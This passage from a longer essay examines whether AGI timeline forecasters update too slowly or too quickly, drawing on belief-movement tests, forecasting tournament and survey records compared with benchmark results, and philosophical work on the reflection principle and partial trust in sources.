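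The pattern was similar when 500 basketball fans estimated each team's chance of winning an imaginary game. The fans gave a basket in the first quarter about 1.6 times its proper weight, though it is only weak evidence of who will win. They gave events in the fourth quarter less than two-thirds of their proper weight.

Augenblick and colleagues applied the movement test to betting prices from about 260,000 sporting events to see whether people with money at stake behave the same way. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and generally too little near the end. The probabilities implied by options on the S&P 500 stock index also moved too much when expiry was far away, but this excess disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. The researchers couldn't measure exactly how informative each piece of news was in these markets, so they used the time left as a substitute.

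Most AI news is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by a particular year. If AGI forecasters behave like the people in these studies, they will overreact to a typical benchmark result and underreact to rare, decisive evidence. The complaints that they update too slowly and too quickly could then both be right, about different pieces of news. However, Augenblick and colleagues expect exceptions where people ignore very weak evidence or can't tell whether it should raise or lower their forecast, which is often hard to tell with AI news.

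Confidence in the starting estimate may also affect how much people update. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed people a grid of black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The share of white squares gave the prior probability that a randomly chosen square was white. Participants then saw a test result that was correct either 60% or 80% of the time. After the longer look, they were more confident in their prior and underreacted even more to the test result. Under Bayes' rule, uncertainty about the prior should make no difference here if the average estimate stays the same. Someone who has spent months building a timeline model might similarly give new evidence too little weight, although the experiment did not test forecasts about the world.

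### Why AGI timelines are hard to test

Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% and eventually learns the answer produces an average movement of 0.09, so the analyst would need about 34 such questions, or 12 if the forecasts started at 50%. Even then, the test would often miss moderate mistakes. In simulations with ten questions, it had only a 13% chance of detecting forecasters who gave evidence 85% of its proper weight.

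AGI doesn't provide that many separate questions. The chance of AGI by 2030 and the chance of AGI by 2035 depend on mostly the same events, so they usually rise and fall together. Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems, because they share evidence and influence one another. If a hundred people shorten their timelines after reading one METR report, the analyst has learned how people reacted to only one piece of evidence. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this in the tournament data by treating forecasts about the same event as related.

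Much of the public record is also in the wrong form for these tests, because most published AGI forecasts are median dates, and medians don't have to be martingales. Mean dates can be tested with a version of the movement test, in which the expected sum of the squared changes equals the expected fall in the variance, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. But forecasters seldom publish the variance. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without it or some limit on the possible dates, any sequence of mean dates, however wildly it swings, could be very likely for a coherent forecaster.

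Greenblatt's credence that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 is in the right form, but it shows another difficulty. It rose from about 15% to about 26%, a movement of 0.11², or about 0.012. His uncertainty also rose, by about 0.065, because 26% is closer to 50%. A coherent forecaster's movement should match the fall in uncertainty on average, so this update has excess movement of about 0.077. This suggests over-reaction, although a critic might say that he had been too slow to reach 26%.

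Every rise that starts below 50% counts as excess movement in this way, and every rise that starts above 50% counts in the opposite direction. If AGI is coming soon and a forecaster who updates too slowly has raised her probability only halfway to 100%, her record so far will look like that of someone who overreacts. Such misleading results would average out over many unrelated questions, but most forecasters' probabilities for AGI are rising together.

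Noise also biases the results toward over-reaction. Suppose a forecaster's stated numbers differ from her considered credence by random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each update then adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to her excess movement on average. Ten updates add 0.05, which is more than half of the 0.09 total movement expected for a claim that starts at 10%. Greenblatt called his own guesses unstable, so errors of this size are plausible. They could hide real sluggishness by making changes appear to reverse. An analyst could estimate the noise by asking forecasters the same question twice, a few days apart, with no news in between.

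The result also depends on how the analyst chooses the records. The expected change is zero for forecasters chosen in advance, but not for those who attracted attention because their dates kept moving earlier. A fair test would have to include people whose dates moved later and people who never changed their forecasts.

Even with better data, these tests can't show whether a forecaster's beliefs match the world. If someone updates perfectly on a mistaken view of how AI progress works, their updates will look coherent. Augenblick and Rabin note that adding the true outcome to the end of each record exposes many errors of this kind. For AGI, that outcome won't be known until AGI arrives or the forecast dates pass.

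## Do the repeated shortenings show that forecasters were miscalibrated?

In 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Facebook that a slightly better Bayesian spends a lifetime watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He thought the better Bayesian would have made the same updates six years earlier, and that a sane person's beliefs should move like a random walk. He also wondered whether Metaculus users would give saner answers if they had to forecast what their own forecast would be in three years.

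If the forecast were a probability, that extra question could show that forecasters expected it to drift. But the main Metaculus questions are about dates, and a coherent crowd can expect its median date to move. The future median would also have been hard to guess. In 2023, the median date for weakly general AI fell to January 2026. Someone who expected it to keep getting earlier would have been wrong, because about three years later it was September 2027.

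Readers of Lewis's post disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant. One thought he was talking only about AI, and was saying that Metaculus users should have expected the recent advances and so had no reason to move much when they came. Another replied that the quoted words are about updating in general. If the first reader is right, Yudkowsky's criticism is that forecasters expected too little of AI at the start, and they may have updated perfectly well from there. The second reading implies that they also update slowly on subjects like elections and wars, but SimonM's test of about 1,000 Metaculus questions found little sign of that.

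A third reader treated the one-way run as weak evidence of sluggish updating. They guessed that sluggish forecasters are about twice as likely as correct ones to produce such a run, but admitted that the ratio was "really fully made up". With that ratio, someone who gave sluggishness a one in three chance before seeing the run should raise it to one in two, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. This reader thought sluggish updating was common, partly from personal experience. Lewis guessed that weaker forecasters instead tend to be overconfident and react too much to recent news.

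### Four explanations for a run of earlier dates

A forecaster whose dates keep getting earlier may have started with a poor prior and updated it correctly. She may have updated too little each time, so that later revisions still had to account for old evidence. Her prior may have been reasonable and her updates correct, but something unlikely happened. Or the definition of the target may have changed, so that her forecasts are about different events.

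A poor prior can produce a long run without any sluggishness. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many months METR's time horizon takes to double. Her prior is a bell curve with a mean of 7 months and a standard deviation of 1.5. Each new reading of the trend has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 months. That is twice the spread of her prior, and the weights depend on the squares, so her prior counts for as much as four readings. If the readings average 4 months at every stage, her estimate after n of them is

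(4 × 7 + n × 4) / (4 + n)

The table compares her with a sluggish forecaster who has the same prior but moves only half the correct distance toward each reading.

| Estimated doubling time, in months | Start | 1 reading | 2 readings | 3 readings | 4 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 7 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Sluggish updating | 7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The correct forecaster revises her estimate downward every time. Before each reading, she thought a rise and a fall equally likely, so she would have given four falls in a row a 1 in 16 chance. Someone who knew the true doubling time was 4 months could have predicted the direction much more confidently.

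Her prior gave only a 2.3% chance to a true doubling time of 4 months or less. We can't tell from that figure alone whether her prior was poor or she was unlucky, because that depends on what she knew when she chose the prior. She was unlucky if the data supported 7 months with a standard deviation of 1.5, but overconfident if they supported a standard deviation of 3. With the wider prior, a single reading would have moved her estimate to 5.5 months, so an overconfident prior looks like slow updating to an observer.

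The two rows of the table move in the same direction and differ only in step size. To tell which is correct, an observer must know how wide the prior was and how noisy the readings were, and forecasters rarely publish either. Lewis suggests checking many resolved questions instead. If a forecaster's first answers are well calibrated but her later ones become steadily more underconfident, she is probably updating too slowly on the evidence.

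The example resembles the real case, because time horizons have recently doubled much faster than their long-run rate of about once every seven months. However, the example assumes that the true doubling time never changes. If progress speeds up, a forecaster who treats the rate as constant will give too much weight to old data, and her estimate will lag behind the true rate even if her arithmetic is correct.

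Changing the question can shift forecasts more than any of this. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares answers to two questions put a few months apart to superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Their median chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists was about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. When a follow-up survey asked about AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy as much, their median was 13% by 2070. Someone who took both for forecasts of "AGI" would think the superforecasters had suddenly become much more skeptical.

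### Where AI progress beat the forecasts

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but many forecasts of nearer AI achievements can now be checked. An early set comes from a 2021 contest run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, which Cotra described in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Superforecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower than theirs.

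The next tournament, in 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities participants had given to the results AI later achieved on four tests.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
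|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If forecasters are well calibrated, events they give a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Here all four events happened. Multiplying their probabilities would make the forecasts look worse than they were, because better reasoning helps an AI on all four tests. But however strongly the outcomes are correlated, the chance of all four can't be higher than the smallest probability in the column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

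These forecasters were too pessimistic about some technologies and too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year were at least 30 times too high. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, although the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which favored the rule.

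Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel that August. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists forecast a lower score. The best models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, and AI reached 53% a year before that.

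Panelists also underestimated AI companies' revenue. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. His own median of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and he thinks they were right.

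The panel's members disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, despite the low median. Some superforecasters may therefore have been much less surprised than the group's record suggests.

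The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. AI solved one of these seven famous problems in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

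The panel had come closer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted a year before the solution, the experts' median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports the 2040 figure. Todd gave the event a 7% chance by December 2027. A single event with a 10% chance is not very surprising, and bad luck would be enough to explain it if it had been the only miss.

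### Did the panel correct itself?

By spring 2026, panelists had seen AI beat many forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on April 20, when the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

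There were 255 days between the opening of the survey and the end of the year. If the time horizon at 80% success doubles about as fast as the one at 50%, the long-run doubling time of 210 days gives

1.5 × 2^(255/210) ≈ 3.5 hours

while the 2025 doubling time of 135 days gives

1.5 × 2^(255/135) ≈ 5.6 hours

The experts' and superforecasters' medians match the long-run trend almost exactly. Both groups forecast as if the faster progress of the previous two years would stop, or had never happened. Sluggish updating would produce forecasts like these, but so could answering a survey question quickly. Todd describes his answers to the panel as rushed. He forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October that forecast seemed on track.

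The same survey measured how much the panel's broader views had moved by repeating a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040 compared with earlier technologies. Participants answered on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

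This is unusually clean evidence because the question and the people stayed the same, and an expected level on a scale should not drift on average. A single rise can't show a violation, but these small moves are very different from the AI Futures Project's. The typical expert on this panel has not moved sharply toward an early date, and gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree that AGI exists before 2100, with a median of 2050 if that happens.

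### Forecasts that came out about right

AI researchers' forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander scored a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. By 2023, six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late, with only one outside the researchers' 90% range. Planned Obsolescence notes that AI progressed more slowly than expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

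A 2022 survey with the same questions did much worse. Nine milestones came early and none came late. None could have been late, because the earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander scored the forecasts in 2023, so this count is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems. But eight of the nine came before the start of the researchers' 90% range. The researchers had given each less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, so they should have expected at most about three of the 32 milestones to come that early.

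Some of those milestones had already been reached before the 2022 survey went out, which may have confused respondents. AI had beaten a world champion at poker in 2019, for example, yet the median forecast was 2027. Such confusion can't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

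Alexander found a likely reason by comparing the surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date moved about three years later. He suspects that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but solvable problem, and would pick much the same number whenever they were asked. In 2016, this happened to produce good dates for the easier milestones. By 2022, AI was about to reach those milestones, so the same number of years gave dates that were too late. Only 45 of the 740 people in the second survey had answered the first, so the comparison shows how the field's answers changed rather than how individuals changed their minds.

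Mathematical proofs were an exception. The researchers' date for AI to prove theorems of the kind that top journals publish moved 29 years earlier, from 2066 in the first survey to 2037 in the second. The new date was still about a decade too late.

By mid-2022, an analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had instead found weak, inconclusive evidence that users expected more progress than occurred. Alexander also cites a comparison of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus users beat a simple statistical rule on both the AI questions and the others, but by less on the AI questions. That could mean that AI is harder to predict, or that Metaculus chose harder questions about it.

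The best evidence against a constant bias comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. The survey had 421 respondents, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

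| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
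| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two medians were almost exact, and respondents overestimated both SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. Their worst forecast was for revenue, which they underestimated. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19 billion.

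The final median forecast for FrontierMath came out so close partly because later respondents had seen the score of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open, and raised their forecasts. Where the table gives two starting scores, the higher one is o3's. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had already beaten the median forecast of the people who answered before the announcement. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was therefore already too low at the end of 2024.

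This still helps to separate a poor prior from bad luck. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of that year. In the second half of 2025, Todd and most of the institute's panel had more evidence but forecast a lower score for a year later. Because the AI Digest respondents saw the progress coming, bad luck is a weaker excuse, and the panel's prior was probably too low, although some crowd will always look good by chance.

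The AI Futures Project, much criticized for its changing dates, at first expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70–90%. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had been surprisingly slow, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

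*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so events can lag the scenario without their forecast being too early. The lag does show that people with early dates can be surprised by how slow things are. In November, METR's report surprised them by how fast things were moving.

### What went wrong in Todd's forecasts

Todd gives two main reasons for his misses. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

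A forecast that falls between two trends can be coherent. Suppose a forecaster thinks a score would reach 20% on the old trend and 60% on the new one, and finds the two trends equally plausible. Her average forecast should be 40%. That forecast will be wrong whichever trend continues, and if the faster one does, AI will look as if it has beaten her expectations. After seeing a score of 60%, she should give up most of her belief in the slow trend, and her next forecast should not be predictably too low. If she keeps forecasting midway between the trends, she is updating too slowly.

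Mistaking exponential growth for linear growth is harder to excuse. Suppose scores on a benchmark go 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. A forecaster who always adds the latest increase to the latest score will predict 6%, 12% and 24% when the results are 8%, 16% and 32%. Her predictions are too low by a growing margin because she assumes linear growth, even though she takes full account of each new score. She could correct this by plotting the scores on a logarithmic scale, but not by updating more strongly.

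Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward. If so, a poor prior and a wrong model explain his record better than a lasting tendency to update too slowly. But this is his own account, written when he knew the results, and it covers less than a year of corrected forecasts. He also admits he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

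Steinhardt's record is similar. After his large miss on MATH, he published new forecasts in mid-2022 for the following summer. According to Planned Obsolescence, the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both near the middle. Two results are too few to prove that he had become well calibrated, but a forecaster who had updated only a little after the earlier miss would probably have been too low again.

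### Was the direction always predictable?

The reversal in 2025 is evidence against the view that the next change in timelines was always obvious. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recalls that short timelines became popular in the AI world after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Opinion swung back in the second half of the year, and forecast dates became even later than they had been before those models. Someone who had followed the advice to "update now" in early 2025 by shortening their timelines even more would have ended the year further from the forecasters they were trying to anticipate.

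A year without AGI is enough to move forecast dates later, but forecasters gave more specific reasons for most of the 2025 changes. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in April 2026, it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions.

Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2027 to 2030 and then most of the way back, which looks more like ordinary learning or overreaction than sluggishness. A forecaster who is updating too slowly toward an early date should not move to a later one without new evidence for it. The reversal is weaker evidence about other people, because an AI researcher who answers one survey every few years could be very sluggish and the surveys could miss any reversal in 2025.

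The reversal also doesn't show that the critics were wrong about AI. Someone in 2025 could have correctly predicted that benchmark scores would rise faster than most people expected, yet failed to predict that forecasters would move to later dates. Yudkowsky's 2022 complaint came before Metaculus's largest fall, so he deserves some credit for predicting the direction. However, his complaint contained no dates or probabilities to score, and the crowd's forecast would also have moved toward that of Lewis's overconfident forecaster for much of that time.

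### Why a hundred forecasters can count as two

It may seem that so many people could not have moved the same way by chance. This would be a strong argument if they had moved independently. Suppose that each forecaster's error has the same spread, and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. The average of n forecasts then contains only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

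independent forecasts. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding thousands more could never raise it above 1/r, which is exactly two.

AGI forecasters have good reasons to update in the same direction. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all did so, mostly because of one METR report. Forecasters also learn from each other's changes. Hadshar reports that teams in the 2022 tournament gave "other forecasts have moved forward lately" as an argument for shorter timelines. During that tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI also fell by 38%. The superforecasters may have been sharing good evidence, but their later errors would still tend to be the same.

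Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts account for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Experts who disagree widely can still all change their forecasts at the same time for the same reason, so their disagreement does not make the changes independent.

Test results also overlap, since FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problem all depend on how well AI does mathematics. On a reasonable count, the many failed forecasts since 2021 come from about four surprises: the jump in test scores in 2022, ChatGPT, the reasoning models of late 2024, and the acceleration of 2026. A fair record must also include quieter periods, such as the months in 2025 when forecasters waited for very large jumps that didn't come.

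### Which forecasters does the evidence count against?

Superforecasters have the clearest record of miscalibration about AI's abilities. Their medians were too low in the contests of 2021 and 2022 and on the panel in 2025, and in spring 2026 they still expected the slower trend. A poor prior is enough to explain the first misses, but it explains the later ones less well, because by then it was clear that forecasts of this kind had been too low. Superforecasters therefore probably updated somewhat too slowly, although the panels had different members and some answers were hasty.

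The experts in the same tournaments made a smaller version of the same mistake. The evidence that AI researchers in large surveys were miscalibrated is also fairly strong, and the best explanation is that many of them never formed a considered prior. A person who would have said "about ten years" in either 2016 or 2022 is answering a new question each time rather than updating slowly. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies erred slightly in the opposite direction, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

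People who forecast AI closely, such as the AI Digest respondents and the AI Futures Project, have erred in both directions. They underestimated revenue and the recent speed-up of research, but overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and the overall pace of progress in 2025. Poor assumptions about particular trends, some bad luck and changed definitions explain their shifting dates at least as well as slow updating does, so the evidence for a general fault in how they update is weak.

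The Metaculus crowd is the hardest to judge. Its 17-year fall between 2022 and 2023 looks like miscalibration, but new users were joining throughout. The most useful evidence would be how likely the crowd in early 2022 thought weakly general AI was by January 2026. By the limit on medians, a coherent crowd could have thought the fall at most twice as likely as that. If the crowd gave weakly general AI by that date a 2% chance, it should have given the fall at most a 4% chance, and its prior was almost certainly too narrow.

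None of this shows that anyone's AGI date was too late. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the resolved questions and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires. Its example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with that view could have forecast every benchmark score correctly without having any reason to change their AGI date.

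## When should a forecaster make an expected update now?

A forecaster should make an expected update now if the probability she expects, on average, to assign to a fixed claim later differs from her present one, and she trusts her later judgment more than her present judgment. Knowing only the likely direction of the change isn't enough. She can calculate the expected change, but deciding whether to trust her later judgment is harder, because people sometimes expect to become worse judges.

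### The reflection principle

Conservation of expected evidence describes someone who is sure to update by Bayes' rule. Real people forget things, get carried away and ignore evidence, so the credence a person expects to hold next year may differ from the one her evidence will support. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should defer to her later credence anyway. His reflection principle is

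P(A | my later credence in A will be x) = x

If a forecaster learned only that her credence would be 50% next year, she should move to 50% today. If she doesn't know what her credence will be, she should be at the probability-weighted average of her possible later credences.

A weaker version needs no exact probabilities. It requires that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions she might later hold (van Fraassen 1995, *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*). In van Fraassen's example, a weather forecaster announces at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain is 50%, then revises the forecast overnight by following his own manual. Someone reads the manual and finds that, whatever data come in, the 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20%. The forecaster can see that his announcement conflicts with his manual without knowing how likely each set of data is.

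The best-known argument for the reflection principle uses bets. Carlsmith imagines someone who says she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if a future model, GPT-6, turns out to be "scary smart". A bettor offers her $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens (assuming someone could collect), with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She agrees because she expects to value the ticket at $20 in that case. But when GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, she moves to 50% and has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

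If she then buys the same ticket back for $50, she has lost $20 whether or not the catastrophe happens. She loses nothing if GPT-6 is unimpressive, but the bettor can add a side bet that makes her lose in that case too. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the model will be scary smart, so she should consider it fair to win $4 if it is and pay $16 if it isn't. With the side bet, she loses $16 however smart the model is. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. It proves that her plans conflict, but it doesn't show whether the 20% or the 50% is the mistake.

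In van Fraassen's original argument, the bets depend on the person's later credence rather than on a public event such as a model release. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that the bettor would then need to know that credence with no chance of error. A bettor who misjudges it may fail to offer the last bet, and the other person can then make a net gain. This objection doesn't apply to someone who plans to react to a public event in a way that breaks Bayes' rule, as in Carlsmith's ticket example. By 1995, van Fraassen had stopped relying on bets and argued instead that a forecaster who knows about such a conflict and leaves it alone isn't doing the job properly.

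### When the later judgment will be worse

A forecaster shouldn't follow the reflection principle when she expects her judgment to get worse. Someone eating spaghetti may know that she will later forget this dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten. Her credence that she ate it tonight will then be 10%, but she shouldn't lower it to 10% while she is eating it. Similarly, someone about to take a drug that convinces people they can fly shouldn't start believing it in advance. In Carlsmith's example, a nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, but this gives her no reason to raise her estimate before boarding.

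Van Fraassen replies that some of these later states aren't really opinions. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would make him want to steer toward the rocks, but by then he would have lost control of his judgment. People who will still have control should resolve to change their minds only for good reasons. This defense saves the principle by narrowing what counts as a later opinion, and the cases that matter here are borderline ones, such as a forecaster excited by a product launch.

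Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states the exception more exactly. A person must obey the reflection principle if she is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and that what she learns will be true. Hardly anyone can be certain of both, so Briggs adds a correction for expected error:

P(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her evidence will support. For example, a magician named Persi is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely. If he is guessing, he still has a 50% chance of being right, so your credence in his report should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. You expect it to be 100%, so D is 5 points. Likewise, a forecaster who expects to say 35% after an impressive release, but thinks 5 of those points will come from excitement,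 should count that outcome as 30%.

The correction can be zero even for someone who expects to make mistakes, as long as she is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. Many forecasters are probably closer to this than to the nervous flyer, because they know they will misjudge the next model but can't say in which direction.

The decision is harder when a new environment will change how someone thinks. Briggs imagines an agnostic who expects to be 90% sure that God exists if she joins a university department whose professors think people may choose their beliefs. She should raise her credence now if the department would teach her to notice real evidence, but not if it would only lower her standards. The same applies to a forecaster about to join an AI company. If she expects her probability of AGI by a given date to rise from 20% to 30% there, and thinks half of the rise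 will come from what her colleagues know, she should already be at 25%.

Briggs also argues that violating the reflection principle may show only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be faulty, and not incoherence. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, a reply to Briggs, argues that the test for telling the two apart misclassifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Philosophers still disagree about why the principle fails, but Spohn (2023) calls it well known that it holds only under restrictions.

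### Information that may be wrong

Briggs's second condition, that the evidence be true, is hard to meet in AI forecasting because much of the news comes from companies with products to sell. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) works out how someone should update if she isn't sure that a source works as described. The paper is about trust in information rather than in one's future self, but trust in information affects how large a reaction a forecaster should plan for.

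With complete trust, only the ratio of two probabilities matters: how likely the report was if the claim is true and how likely it was if the claim is false. With partial trust, the forecaster replaces each probability with a mixture:

trust × probability if the source is sound + (1 − trust) × probability if it isn't

A report that a reliable source would rarely make is then much weaker evidence, because it makes it more plausible that the source is unreliable. Noor and Yang compare it to an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so unusual that it suggests a scam.

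In the table, a forecaster starts with a 20% credence in AGI by 2032 and hears a report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An unsound source would make the report 25% of the time either way.

| Chance of the report from a sound source | Credence with complete trust | Credence with 80% trust |
|---|---|---|
| 40% if true, 10% if false | 50% | 42% |
| 4% if true, 1% if false | 50% | 26% |

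A forecaster who moves only from 20% to 26% on dramatic news may look slow to update but could still be following Bayes' rule. Trust matters for METR's November estimate because outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

### Why people react late

Carlsmith thinks people react late because their gut feelings lag behind their reasoning. They can conclude from a trend that much better models are coming, but they don't feel it until the models arrive. He quotes Katja Grace, who says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it hasn't happened yet.

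He noticed the problem in himself. A friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he had agreed. Some months later, researchers published a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. When he saw a picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation, although the paper showed only what he had already expected.

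His numerical example uses the same GPT-6 as the bet. These figures are probabilities of a catastrophe from AI and have nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be scary smart. If it is, she will put the risk at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her credence today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far away, and when she imagines it she doesn't feel the fear that she will feel later. She guesses that she would be at 20% after seeing it, which gives

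0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

She expects the same models in both calculations. The whole difference of 24 points comes from how well she imagines her own reaction.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in the 5% estimate discussed earlier. He noticed it before advanced AI arrived, by asking how he expected to feel when facing it. He advises forecasters in such cases to say "oops" and adopt the better number, even if that makes their earlier selves look like poor Bayesians.

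In three laboratory experiments, the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues found that supposing an event had happened changed people's beliefs about another event less than learning that it had. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) asked people to plan how they would respond to information they might receive, and found that people treat hypothetical information as less informative than it is. This suggests that imagined reactions are often too small. But neither study was about AI forecasts, and people also overreact to weak news when it is real.

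Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have more data. He also thinks people understand something better when they see it up close, as a soldier understands a casualty figure better than a journalist who has only the number. He applies this in both directions, so if his later self sees advanced AI and feels calmer, that is evidence that he is too worried now. But gut reactions can also be too weak up close, because anything that happens in ordinary surroundings soon seems normal.

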